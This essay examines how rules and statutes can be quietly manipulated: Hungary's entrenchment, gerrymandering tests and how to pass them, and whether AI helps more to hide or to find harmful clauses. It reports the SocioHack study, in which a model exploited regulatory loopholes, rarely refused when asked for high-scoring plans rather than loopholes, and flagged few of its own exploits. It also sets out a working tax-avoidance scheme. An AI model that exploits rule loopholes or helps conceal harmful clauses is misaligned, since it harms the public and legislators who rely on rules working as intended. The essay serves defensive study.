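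If a person had written the draft, the investigator could question them and read their emails. With a chatbot, the investigator could run the same model again and produce 200 new drafts, provided the ministry kept the prompt and the exact model version. If 180 of them set the limit near €30 billion, the model has a tendency to do so, and the investigator could then check whether other companies' models share it. Rerunning the model gives better evidence about causes than a human drafter can usually provide, but it doesn't establish intent.

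If only two of the 200 drafts had such a high limit, the official might have received an unusual draft by chance, or might have asked for a hundred drafts and kept the one that suited the bank. In the second case, the official would have decided the outcome, even though the prompt would look innocent and the AI would have written every word. Only a record of the discarded drafts could reveal this selection.

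### Ordinary rules in a harmful combination

A government can entrench itself through rules that each look acceptable on their own. In *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism*, Scheppele (2013), a Princeton professor who has studied Hungary for decades, calls the result a "Frankenstate", after the monster that Victor Frankenstein assembled from parts of ordinary bodies. She writes: "No one part is objectionable; the horror emerges from the combinations."

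Her example is Hungary under Viktor Orbán. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, won 53% of the party-list vote in a free election, which gave it 68% of the seats under the election law. Parliament had only one chamber, and it could change the constitution with a single two-thirds vote. Within three years, Hungary had a new constitution and more than 400 new laws.

Much of this looked like good government. Fidesz increased the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats. It lengthened terms of office at bodies such as the audit office and the election commission, which normally makes officials more independent, but only after removing the leaders who weren't loyal to the party. When critics objected to any one rule, the government could name another democracy that had it.

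Correcting one rule didn't necessarily fix the combination either. Fidesz suddenly lowered the judges' retirement age, which removed many senior judges. It also gave the head of a new judicial office the power to move any case to any court. Hungary's Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice both ruled against the lower retirement age. The government complied and took the judges back, but not in their old leadership positions. Scheppele expected them to get routine cases that didn't matter to Fidesz.

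Scheppele's account of the planning suggests that investigators may not find a guilty author. While in opposition, Fidesz hired many private law firms to prepare the takeover and gave each a small piece. Scheppele says it isn't clear that the lawyers understood what they were working on. An investigator who questioned any one of them might have heard an honest and innocent explanation.

### How the budget trap worked

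One combination concerned the national budget. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, identifies the articles of the constitution involved and the terms of the officials. Most of the pieces have counterparts in other democracies:

| Rule in Hungary | Counterpart elsewhere | Role in the trap |
|---|---|---|
| A three-member Fiscal Council must consent to the budget | Many democracies have fiscal councils, though most can only advise | Two loyal members can block a budget |
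| Parliament must pass a budget by 31 March | Many legislatures have budget deadlines | A delay becomes a constitutional failure |
| The president can dissolve parliament if it misses the deadline | Poland's president has a similar power | A loyal president can force a new election |
| The council's members have terms ending in 2029, 2031 and 2034 | The head of the US Government Accountability Office serves for 15 years | The members stay after their party loses |

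Suppose an opposition party wins an election and sends its budget to the council in February. The law as Scheppele described it in 2013 set no deadline for a veto, so the council can wait until 30 March to veto the budget. Parliament then has one day to agree on another, which the council can also veto. On 1 April the president dissolves parliament. The new government has lost power within a year of winning it, and every official has followed the law.

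The council's veto was unusual by itself, so a careful reader might have questioned it. But a checklist wouldn't show how it interacted with the other three rules. Nor could anyone check every possible interaction, since 400 laws form 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million groups of three, and this trap needs four rules. Scheppele found the trap by imagining that the opposition had won and working out what would happen next. She published her analysis about a year after the constitution took effect, and 13 years before there was a government the trap could have affected.

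A determined critic can use this style of argument to make almost any constitution look like a monster. In the United States, a candidate can win the presidency with fewer votes than the loser, and then appoint judges for life with the approval of a Senate in which Wyoming has as many seats as California. Nobody designed those rules together to keep one party in power. In Hungary, one party adopted the rules within three years and put its own people in every office the rules depended on. The records of those votes and appointments are much better evidence of a plan than the wording of the rules.

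### What the 2026 election showed

Orbán lost in April 2026 to Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, and his party Tisza. The election law that had protected Orbán made his defeat much worse. Scheppele (2026) explains in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that some rural districts had only 30,000 voters while some urban ones had 90,000, so a rural vote could count three times as much. The party that won enough of the countryside also gained extra seats, well beyond its share of the vote, and that party had always been Fidesz. Magyar visited about 700 places in rural Hungary over two years, according to Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary’s Narrow Path Back to Democracy* (2026), and Tisza won 96 of the 106 districts and 71% of all the seats.

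The incumbents' defeat shows that Scheppele was too pessimistic in 2013, when she wrote that such a system left challengers with hopeless odds. But it hardly proves that the elections were fair, since it took 16 years, several years of high inflation and a challenger who knew the system from the inside.

The entrenched officials also gave way sooner than she expected. In her July essay, Scheppele predicted that the president, Tamás Sulyok, and the Constitutional Court would almost certainly stall the most important reforms. On 13 July, parliament passed the constitution's 17th amendment, which removed Sulyok from office. The vote was 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session (Spike, 2026, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*). Sulyok signed the amendment five days later (Euronews, 2026, *Hungarian president Tamás Sulyok signs constitutional amendment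 ending his own mandate*). It also abolished the budget veto, which the Polish research institute OSW says was done to stop Fidesz appointees from bringing about the dissolution of parliament. Because the veto was abolished before anyone could use it this way, nobody knows whether it would have worked.

All this was possible only because Tisza had more than the 133 of 199 seats needed to amend the constitution. With 132 it would still have won a landslide, but it would have had to govern with the veto, the president and the judges in place. The entrenchment protected much better against an ordinary majority than against a two-thirds majority, which Orbán's own election law made easier to win.

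### Repairs that look like the damage

Hungary's new government has used some of the same methods as the old one. A monitor that judged each change separately would have trouble telling them apart:

| Subject | Under Fidesz | Under Tisza |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' age | Lowered the retirement age for all judges to 62, forcing out senior judges | Set a limit of 70 for the Constitutional Court, whose president was 70 |
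| Officials in mid-term | Replaced heads of independent bodies | Ended the term of the country's president |
| Laws that need a two-thirds vote to change | Added many, including on everyday policy | Returned subjects such as tax to ordinary majorities |
| Prime minister's time in office | No limit | Eight years in total, which also binds Magyar |

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) explicitly makes the comparison on judges' ages and objects that the plan to remove the two presidents lacked due-process safeguards. The constitution already provided for impeachment, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted it, and the government chose not to use it. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) also reports that the public had only five days to comment, although the law on consulting the public about draft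 legislation requires at least eight.

A July article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a website about constitutional law, defends the amendment as a justified exception that will be temporary. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek welcome some of the changes as necessary but warn that others could hold back the restoration of the rule of law.

The Constitutional Court didn't settle the matter. In August it rejected the challenges to both of the new government's amendments (Verfassungsblog, 2026) because it may not review the content of constitutional amendments. Fidesz introduced that restriction in 2013, and supporters of democracy criticised it at the time.

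Looking at the changes in combination helps somewhat. Those in the last two rows of the table make it easier for a future majority to change policy and harder for one person to stay in power, which is the opposite of what Orbán's system did. But the eight-year limit also disqualifies Orbán, who has already served 20 years, so it can accurately be called both a rule written against one man and a sensible limit.

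How Tisza handles the election law may be a better indication of its intentions, because the law now favours Tisza by giving it extra seats. In ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele lists redesigning the electoral system among the most urgent reforms. If Tisza replaces the law, it will give up that advantage, which a party planning to entrench itself would be reluctant to do.

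### A formal test for district maps

Researchers can replace some of this judgement with mathematics when the rule is a map of electoral districts. A party that draws the districts can pack its opponents' voters into a few of them and spread the rest thinly over the others. But a lopsided result may have an innocent cause. Republicans often get more than 30% of the vote in Massachusetts and haven't won a US House seat there since 1994. The mathematician Moon Duchin and her colleagues found that, with the votes cast in several elections, no lawful map would have given Republicans a seat, because their voters were spread too evenly across the state.

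It therefore makes more sense to compare a map with other possible maps of the same state than with each party's share of the vote. Software can produce the alternatives:

1. It starts with the enacted map and the votes from a past election in each precinct, the smallest area with its own count.
2. It picks a random precinct on the border between two districts and moves it to the other district. If this breaks a rule, for example by making the districts' populations too unequal or cutting one into two pieces, the software cancels the move.
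3. It scores the new map by how much it favours one party.
4. It repeats this millions of times and ranks the enacted map among all the maps along the way.

If small random changes to an electoral map nearly always make it worse for the party that drew it, somebody probably adjusted the map to favor that party. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the map-makers ignored party.

The difficulty is that each map closely resembles the one before. The software might need an impossibly long time to reach a representative sample of all lawful maps, and usually nobody can calculate how long. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2017), in *Assessing Significance in a Markov Chain without Mixing*, found a way round this. They proved that if the enacted map is typical of the neutral process, the probability that it ranks among the most extreme fraction ε of the maps on the walk is at most

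√(2ε)

If the enacted map is among the most extreme one in a million, ε is 0.000001 and the probability is at most about 0.0014, or 1 in 700. This holds for a walk of any length.

The starting point of a random walk is extreme surprisingly often. A gambler who bets one dollar on each of a million fair coin tosses has about a 0.08% chance of never falling below the amount he started with, which is 800 times the one-in-a-million chance one might have expected.

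The proof starts with *p*, the probability that a typical map ranks among the most extreme fraction ε of a walk that starts from it. The process looks the same backwards as forwards, so for a map in the middle of a long walk, the steps before it and the steps after it are like two separate walks that both start there. The chance that the map is extreme in both directions is at least *p*², and a map that is extreme in both ranks among the most extreme 2ε of the whole walk. Only a fraction 2ε of the maps can rank that high, so *p*² is at most 2ε, and *p* is at most √(2ε).

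A very low probability shows that the map isn't typical of the neutral process the researchers programmed, but not why it isn't. The map-makers may have wanted to protect sitting members of both parties or keep a community together, so a careful expert adds such aims to the process and repeats the test.

### Pennsylvania, then the Supreme Court

The test had its greatest success in Pennsylvania. The Republican legislature drew the map of the state's 18 congressional districts in 2011, and Republicans won 13 seats in each of the next three elections. In 2012 they did so with slightly fewer votes than the Democrats. When voters challenged the map in court, Pegden testified that it was an extreme outlier. The political scientist Jowei Chen used a different method, generating 500 maps by ordinary districting criteria and another 500 that also protected incumbents. None of the 1,000 maps gave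 Republicans 13 seats.

In January 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the map under the state constitution, which requires elections to be "free and equal". The court set no numerical limit on how extreme a map may be. It treated the simulations as evidence that the legislature had put party advantage ahead of traditional aims such as compact districts. The court then imposed its own map, and each party won nine seats that November.

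The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). The main case concerned North Carolina, where Republicans held 10 of the 13 seats. Chen had generated 3,000 maps for the state, and Democrats would have won at least one more seat under every one. The intent was also clear. A Republican legislator had openly said he wanted a map that gave his party 10 seats because he didn't think 11 was possible.

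By five votes to four, the Court held that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. Chief Justice John Roberts didn't deny that the map was partisan, but he argued that the Constitution gives judges no standard for how much partisanship is too much. A simulation can show that a map is more extreme than 99% of the alternatives, but someone still has to decide whether to set the limit at 99%, at 95% or not at all.

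The Court left the states free to set their own standards, but those standards may not last. North Carolina's supreme court struck down a partisan map in 2022. In 2023, after an election had changed the court's majority, it reversed itself and ruled that it couldn't hear such cases either.

By the time Texas redrew its districts in 2025, a state could defend a map in court by saying it was drawn for party advantage. Opponents argued that Texas had sorted voters by race, which federal law restricts. When the Supreme Court allowed Texas to use the map that December, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the motive was plainly partisan, as it was for the map California drew in response. Aziz Huq told Gultasli that the Court's decisions over the following months greatly weakened the remaining limits on gerrymandering, and that Florida and other states also redrew their maps. When the motive is this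 open, an outlier test reveals little that isn't already known, and most of these maps aren't manipulation as defined here.

### Drawing a map to pass the test

A party that wants to hide its aims can run the test on its own maps. The methods are public and the software is free, so map-makers can check thousands of candidate maps before publishing one.

In an invented state with 13 seats, the party in charge generates 1,000 lawful maps and finds that 8 would give it ten seats, 60 would give it nine, and the rest would give it eight or fewer. If courts reject any map in the most extreme 1%, a ten-seat map fails, because only 0.8% of the maps are that favourable. A nine-seat map passes, since 6.8% are at least that favourable. The party adopts one of the 60 and truthfully says that the map passed a neutral test. The test was still useful because it limited the party to nine seats instead of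 ten, but it didn't detect that the party was trying to gain an advantage.

The theorem of Chikina and colleagues makes a map even harder to flag. To get a probability below 1%, ε has to be below 1 in 20,000. A map that ranks among the most extreme 1 in 10,000 has a bound of 1.4%, so it would not be flagged at the 1% level, even though almost every small change makes it less partisan.

Map-makers can also choose a map that looks average on the votes used in the test but preserves the party's advantage in a year when it does badly. A legislature can also change which maps are lawful. If it requires maps to keep cities whole, and one party's voters live mostly in cities, every simulated map will pack those voters together. The enacted map will then look typical because the legislature's rule has tilted the simulated maps too. Failing the test is therefore much stronger evidence that a map is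 partisan than passing it is that a map is not.

### Why statutes are harder to test

Such a test would be very useful for other laws, because a monitor could then say that an exemption favours one bank more than 99.9% of the alternatives would. But the method depends on several features that maps have and most statutes lack.

A computer can check whether a district map is lawful by adding up populations and looking at borders. It can make a small random change, usually get another lawful map, and score the result by recounting past votes in the new districts. Moving a random word in a tax law, however, would usually produce nonsense. If the sentence still made sense, someone would have to work out its effect, which might depend on a court ruling ten years later. No one has a list of the lawful alternatives to a statute, or an agreed process for drawing neutral ones at random.

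A rule could instead be compared with other jurisdictions' laws. If 45 American states define "small lender" with a limit below $10 billion and one state sets it at $30 billion, the higher limit needs an explanation. But 50 states is a small sample, and many of the 45 limits may not be independent choices, because states copy each other and the same model bills. The unusual state might differ because it was the only one to write its own law.

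A language model could write thousands of alternatives from the same instructions. A human reviewer could reasonably use them as examples, but they wouldn't be neutral in the sense the theorem requires, because the wording of the instructions and the model's training would both affect them. If the drafter had used the same model, a skewed clause could look typical, since the model would skew the alternatives in the same direction. Using several companies' models would reduce this risk, unless training on similar data had given them all the same skew.

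The method transfers best to rules that are mostly numbers. A government might divide a road fund among 20 regions using a formula that weights population, road length and traffic. A monitor could try all 5,151 combinations of whole-percentage weights that add up to 100% and see where the enacted one ranks for each region. If the transport minister's home region would get less money under all but 10 of them, the minister should have to explain the choice. Someone still has to decide whether a weight of 0% for population is a serious alternative, because every absurd combination left in the list makes the enacted formula look more or less extreme than it is.

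## Does AI help more to hide changes or to find them?

Nobody can test most statutes against thousands of random alternatives, but an AI system can read a clause and work out who benefits from it. Someone who wants to hide that benefit can use the same system. Optimists expect that clauses that hide who benefits will no longer pass unnoticed just because nobody had time to read them. Pessimists think there will be more of these clauses than anyone can check, and that they will be better disguised.

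Hiding a change and finding one require nearly the same skill. A drafter has to work out what a few changed words would do in order to plant a loophole, and a reviewer has to work out the same thing to find it. A better model therefore helps both, though not necessarily equally.

### An automated lobbyist

In their 2023 article on Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier describe how AI could automate microlegislation in three stages:

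1. *Propose a small edit.* A language model trained on past amendments writes many small changes to a bill. Because such models are good at summarising laws, it can also predict whether a human reader would notice what each change does.
2. *Estimate who gains.* An economic model calculates what each change would be worth to a client. The result serves as a score for training the first model to make more profitable proposals.
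3. *Plan its passage.* A model of the links between legislators, agencies, lobbyists and donors estimates what would get the change adopted, such as how likely a contribution of a given size is to flip a vote.

The system's main advantage is scale. If it wrote a million edits, one in 1,000 would benefit the client, and one in 100 of those would escape a reader's notice, it would produce ten usable edits. Lobbyists who drafted ten edits a week would need over 1,900 years to write a million. Sanders and Schneier expect firms that now focus on Congress or one state to spread to many state and local legislatures, where winning a seat costs far less and a single donor has more influence. People would still have to meet the legislators and supply the money, so the system would mostly help those who already have influence.

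In 2023, Sanders and Schneier called lobbyists' use of such tools hypothetical, although the separate technologies existed. People now do use AI to draft laws. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes a Brazilian municipality whose legislators passed a law in 2023 without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Chatbot drafts now reach the House's lawyers too. But there is no public evidence that anyone chose these drafts because readers would miss their effect.

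Evidence for the second stage comes from experiments in which models search rules for profitable gaps. The third stage has the least support. McKay's study suggests that money and fundraisers help predict which amendments senators offer, and a planning system could learn from that pattern. No lobbying firm is publicly known to run all three stages together.

### A model that learned to exploit rules

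In the most detailed experiment, from June 2026, Liu, Mou and colleagues tested whether a model would discover loopholes if it was rewarded only for good outcomes and never told to look for them (*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*). They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two recreate real regulations without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into fictional worlds.

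Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model read the rules and a list of outcomes that gain or lose points, then wrote several plans. In a system about airline tickets, for example, a traveller gets one point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched each plan to a fixed list of possible actions, worked out the consequences and scored them. The first model never saw that list.
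3. Training made the first model more likely to write plans like those that scored well.
4. If a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch, meaning a new rule against it. The model saw the patch in the next round, and any plan that violated it earned nothing.

The researchers then compared the model's strategies with the amendments that real institutions had made. They gave three other methods the same number of attempts, without any training:

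| Method | Historical loopholes rediscovered | Strategies that matched a real amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on its scores | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Ask for all the plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Combine and vary earlier attempts | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Ask repeatedly, showing the patches so far | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Training helped, but the untrained model, which is free to download, already had most of the ability. It rediscovered more than half the loopholes by making many attempts. On the planted loopholes, the trained models did no better than the best alternative. They found 51.95% in the invented systems, against 52.39%, and 52.10% in the fictional ones, against 60.60%. However, a model trained only on the historical systems did over 15 percentage points better on both planted sets than models trained on those sets. Practice on old laws may therefore help a model find loopholes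 in new ones.

The usual safeguards did little. The model often refused direct requests for loopholes, but almost never refused requests for a high-scoring plan that led to the same result. When asked to review its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

The headline figure should be read with some caution because the historical loopholes are public knowledge. One plan for the airline system matched nine of the ten real amendments. It recommended, for example, "hidden city" ticketing, where a traveller buys a cheaper ticket with a connection and gets off there. Travellers have discussed this trick for years, so the model had probably read about it, which it could not have done for a loophole in a bill published yesterday.

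The simulations also simplify how institutions work. A language model judged whether each strategy matched an amendment. Its judgments matched the final human verdict in 93 of 100 sampled cases, although the two people who first labelled those cases agreed on only 83. Liu and colleagues didn't test the strongest commercial models, which might do much better. Four other downloadable models rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes. One of them had only 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop.

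SocioHack is also indirect evidence about manipulation, because the model exploited rules that others had written. Someone who knows which gaps are profitable could try to write one into a bill, or quietly block a bill that would close one. But the experiment didn't test whether legislators would notice.

### Closing loopholes one at a time

Liu and colleagues ran five of the historical systems for 100 rounds instead of ten to see whether the patches would stop the model. It kept finding loopholes, including 64 in the system based on US drug patents, where 58 patches were added to the rules. Many patches banned the visible trick but not the mechanism behind it, so the model wrote subtler plans that followed the wording of the patch and used the same mechanism.

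Liu and colleagues conclude that the contest never settles, but their figures also allow a more hopeful reading. In four of the five systems, the best scores came early and then declined, and in four of the five, no plan in the last round passed. The patches apparently made exploitation harder and less rewarding. But they also added dozens of rules, and a patent law with 58 new exceptions would make it easier for a manipulator to hide another.

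A simpler simulation in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) had a similar result. Rules designed to resist gaming reduced the harm, but the simulated firms still found strategies at the edge of what was allowed.

Legislators can also write a broad standard, such as a ban on arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. Clever wording is less useful against such a standard. But a broad standard gives more discretion to the officials who apply it, which makes conversion easier.

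### Finding the flaw before the vote

A legislature can use the same search. Liu and colleagues suggest running it on a proposed rule before the rule takes effect and having human experts check the results.

Their drug-patent system shows what a legislature might gain. Under US law, the maker of a brand-name drug can delay a cheaper generic version for 30 months by suing over its patents. Companies found ways to get several delays in a row, until Congress limited them to one in 2003. The model's first patch made the same change. Its next patches restricted payments that keep generic drugs off the market, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 could be challenged under antitrust law. Later patches resembled reforms that Congress has debated but not passed. A drafter with such a tool might have closed the gaps before anyone used them, but the model learned from text written long after 2003,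 so its patches aren't good evidence that it could have predicted the gaps.

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that exposed a tax loophole by simulating what taxpayers could do under the rules. The paper argues that public bodies or outside groups could test every new law in public if they had enough computing power. The main obstacle was translating the law into formal rules, which larger language models also did poorly.

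Estonia uses a simpler tool. Many readers missed the drafting error that made online casinos tax-free. SoloAzar's *Estonia faces revenue loss after tax law error leaves online casinos untaxed* reports that, according to the chair of parliament's finance committee, ministry lawyers, committee staff and members had all read the bill. In ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, one of the bill's leading backers said that a ministry comment introduced the mistaken wording in September, a correction removed it in November, and the version for the second reading restored it.

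After the error made the news, Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave the old law and the amendment to Claude and Gemini and asked about inconsistencies. Both found the problem immediately, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*. Ilves then spent a few hours building a tool that checks every draft bill sent to parliament, and officials told him they had used it to correct other mistakes.

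Ilves knew that the short text contained an error and asked the models about that kind of error, so this was not a blind test. Such hints can help a lot. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), the older model GPT-4o answered better when directed to a known inconsistency in the US tax code, but struggled to find it without an expert's guidance. Ilves's tool also reads only the draft, not the whole body of law around it, and he admits that some of its "high risk" warnings are "very pedantic".

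### What cheap reading changes

Governments have tried to review rules systematically without AI. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption proofing legal norms* (2023) lists 13 countries with laws on checking legal texts for openings to corruption. In Lithuania, the agency that does this must publish its assessment, which parliament's website links to the draft bill. But experts can read only a limited number of texts. In *Reboot of customs and procurement of the Ministry of Defence*, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP, reported that it had monitored over 800 acts since the start of the year and carried out 40 evaluations, about one for every 20 acts. The Ukrainian watchdog CHESNO now uses AI to look for corruption risks, as described in its *AI Against Corruption*.

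AI could make it affordable to read everything. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

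The 2019 newspaper investigation of copied bills covered roughly 125,000 bills for each year it studied. If a thorough AI review cost $5 a bill, reviewing a year's bills would cost $625,000. If that cost fell 13-fold each year, the same review would cost about $3,700 after two years. Legal review may not get cheaper that fast, since Epoch AI's estimate comes from tests in mathematics, science and games.

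A lobbyist's costs fall at the same rate, but this probably matters less. A bank that stands to gain $50 million from a clause could already afford the $625,000, while a local newspaper couldn't. Falling prices usually help reviewers more because they had less money to begin with. But lower prices also let smaller companies try microlegislation, so reviewers will have more to find.

### Planted flaws that models missed

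Reading every bill is useful only if the reader understands each bill's effect. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested this understanding more directly than SocioHack did. In software, a zero-day is a flaw that its maker has had no time to fix. A legal zero-day is an undiscovered flaw in the law that would cause serious disruption as soon as someone pointed it out, even without a court case or a new law.

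Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but in 2017 it emerged that many members hadn't realised how other countries' citizenship laws affected them. The discovery forced the deputy prime minister to resign, endangered the government's majority and disrupted its work for about 18 months. Sadler and Sherburn worry that an AI system, or someone using one, could collect legal flaws like this one and reveal them when they would do the most damage.

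For the test, lawyers planted flaws in real acts, spending three to ten hours on each. In one case, they narrowed some definitions in a way that looked unremarkable but legalized a range of normally illegal conduct. Each model received the original act and the altered one, and had to explain what was wrong and why it mattered.

The best of the six models, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10%, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. The others scored between about 2% and 7%. The models failed to work out the consequences of the changes. Finding the changed words was not the difficulty, since the models had both versions and a simple comparison program could do it.

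The test was strict because a model got credit only for finding the intended flaw. However, the lawyers had made the task easier by shortening the acts to fit the models' limits. Sadler and Sherburn expected human experts to do much better, but gave no human scores.

These models date from the first half of 2025, and AI has improved so much since then that their scores are probably a poor guide to current systems. No one appears to have published results for newer models on the same test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested newer models on a related task, with 20 deliberately difficult scenarios in which several construction rules and exceptions interacted. In one scenario about a gap between exceptions, three of four model configurations gave the wrong answer. So newer models can still miss this kind of gap, but one scenario is too few to estimate how often they would miss one in a bill.

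*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used 36 known schemes for avoiding US tax to test whether models could invent such schemes and judge them. To test invention, the researchers gave models the relevant law and a taxpayer's goals, and asked for a scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working one in 11 of 36 cases and Claude 3.5 in 7.

One of these schemes was apparently new. A taxpayer owns most of an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, so one loses exactly what the other gains. The fund first sells the losing bet. The other investors then put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, before the fund sells the winning bet. If each bet moves by $100 and the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 10%, the taxpayer reports a $90 loss but only a $10 gain, even though the fund broke even.

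The models were worse at recognising schemes that don't work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it was certain to fail. Three newer reasoning models still judged 12, 14 and 20 of the altered schemes to be viable. A model that accepts unworkable schemes will give a lobbyist useless clauses and a reviewer false alarms.

### One success against full coverage

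People who expect concealment to win point out that a manipulator needs to succeed only once, while a reviewer has to check everything. If a reviewer catches nine in ten planted clauses, a lobbyist who plants one has a 10% chance of success. If the lobbyist plants one in each of ten bills, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

But the reviewer will also have caught about nine clauses. If each one looks like an innocent drafting error, the lobbyist loses almost nothing. If investigators can trace even one to the lobbyist, they can reread every bill the lobbyist worked on and may find the tenth. The manipulator's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether records and text matching can connect a clause to its author.

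Rehearsal is harder to counter. If a tool such as Ilves's is open to everyone, a manipulator can check drafts with it before submitting them. Suppose the tool flags 990 of 1,000 versions of a clause. The manipulator can submit one of the other ten, and the tool will miss it despite catching 99% of the versions. Map-makers can defeat a test of electoral districts in the same way. A parliament could keep some of its reviewing tools private or use several different ones, but the public would then find it harder to check whether the tools treated every party alike.

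Time favours the reviewer, because a clause's author can't keep rewording it once it becomes law, while reviewers can reread it every year with better models. To stay hidden, a clause selected to get past every tool available in 2026 would also have to get past the tools of 2027 and 2030. The threat of later exposure may deter a company that wants a tax exemption for 20 years, but it will do less to deter a government that only needs to win one election under rules it has altered.

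### More drafts than people can check

AI makes bills quicker to write and read, but people still have to decide what to do about a suspicious clause. SocioHack's long runs produced 219 loopholes in five rule systems. If a lawyer needed three hours to check each one, checking them all would take 657 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Experts spent at least nine hours constructing and verifying each of the 36 tax schemes, and such experts often charge over $1,000 an hour.

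A lobbyist could hide one harmful amendment among 50 harmless ones worded oddly enough to trigger warnings. Reviewers with time to check only ten of the 51, chosen at random, would have about a 20% chance of reaching the harmful one. Reviewers can also be overloaded without anyone intending it, since chatbot drafts already strain the House's lawyers.

An AI reviewer can rank its warnings so that people read the most serious first. A good ranking would help a great deal, but Ilves's "very pedantic" warnings show that a simple ranking isn't good. Legislatures can also control how much text they accept by limiting amendments, setting deadlines for them, or refusing to vote on any clause that nobody has explained. But a majority in a hurry can waive such rules.

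### Who gets the strongest models

The balance could also shift if only one side had the best AI, a danger Forethought calls exclusive access. Evidence on whether this would matter is mixed. Small, free models did fairly well on SocioHack, so finding known types of loophole takes no special access, though finding new types might. Prices are also falling, so any given level of ability soon becomes widely affordable.

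Software companies have tried giving defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected large US firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than any public model at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies the programme's effects. This is possible because there are public records of software flaws, which usually name who found each one, and catalogues of the flaws that attackers have used. In law, only partial records of this kind exist. For example, the US tax authority publishes a list of abusive schemes, which was the source for 29 of the 36 schemes in Blair-Stanek and colleagues' collection.

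Those researchers also gave defenders an advantage on a small scale. They shared all 36 schemes with researchers at the tax authority but published only five, partly so as not to help people avoid tax.

A software company normally wants its own code to be secure, so it is clear who the defender is. This is less clear in a legislature, because the majority controls the text of a bill and may have planted the harmful clause itself. Giving the government the strongest model first would help it catch a lobbyist's hidden changes, but would also help a minister deceive parliament. It would be safer to give the opposition, parliament's own lawyers and some outside reviewers the same model at the same time.

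AI probably helps more to find changes when the text is public well before the vote and the manipulator is careless or can't test drafts against the reviewers' tools. It probably helps more to hide them when the manipulator can run those tests, controls the timetable or has a better model than the reviewers. Manipulators inside a government are more likely to have these advantages than a company trying to slip a paragraph into a bill.

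### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A direct test would plant harmful clauses in realistic bills and compare how many of the clauses are found by people alone, by AI alone, and by both together. Apparently no one has published such a test. Sadler and Sherburn came closest, but scored only AI models. SocioHack planted loopholes to test how well a model could exploit rules, and Estonia's error was already public when Ilves asked about it.

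Sadler and Sherburn suggest writing a new bill that fits into existing law and planting flaws in it, so that models can't recognise changes to an act they saw in training. A fuller version might use 120 new bills, 60 with a harmful clause and 60 with something odd but harmless, so that reviewers who flagged everything would score badly. The harmful clauses would take lawyers three to ten hours each, or 180 to 600 hours in total, plus the time to write the bills. If one group caught 30 of the clauses and another caught 42, a gap that large would have only about a one in 40 chance of appearing between equally good groups, but a gap between 30 and 34 could easily be luck.

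The joint group might not do best. Lawyers who get a clean report from an AI system may read less carefully, and those who get 20 pedantic warnings may ignore the next one. All three groups would need the same deadline, matching the time a real committee has.

The researchers should then repeat the test after letting the drafters of the harmful clauses use the AI reviewer and reword anything it caught. The drop in the detection rate would measure how much access to the reviewer helps them hide clauses. A year later, the researchers could run newer models on the same bills to see whether the reworded clauses are still hidden. If reviewers caught 80% of the clauses in the first round and 75% after the rewording, the pessimists' case would be much weaker. If the rate fell from 80% to 10%, a parliament would be unwise to rely on any reviewing tool that the public can also use.

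## How early could monitoring notice, and at what price in false alarms?

A test with 120 bills, half of them harmful, would show how many planted clauses a reviewer catches. It would be much less useful for estimating how often the reviewer's warnings would be correct in a real legislature, where harmful clauses are probably far rarer.

People who trust monitoring hope to notice a manipulated rule within weeks or months, while it is still easy to reverse. Sceptics reply that a monitor sensitive enough to be that fast will raise so many false alarms that nobody will listen to it. Arithmetic can settle some of this disagreement. The figures for the monitors below are invented, because nobody has measured how well a real one performs.

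### Ten manipulated bills in 10,000

Suppose a legislature considers 10,000 bills, of which 10 are manipulated. A monitor catches 90% of the manipulated bills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Manipulated | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | About 500 | About 509 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 9,490 | About 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

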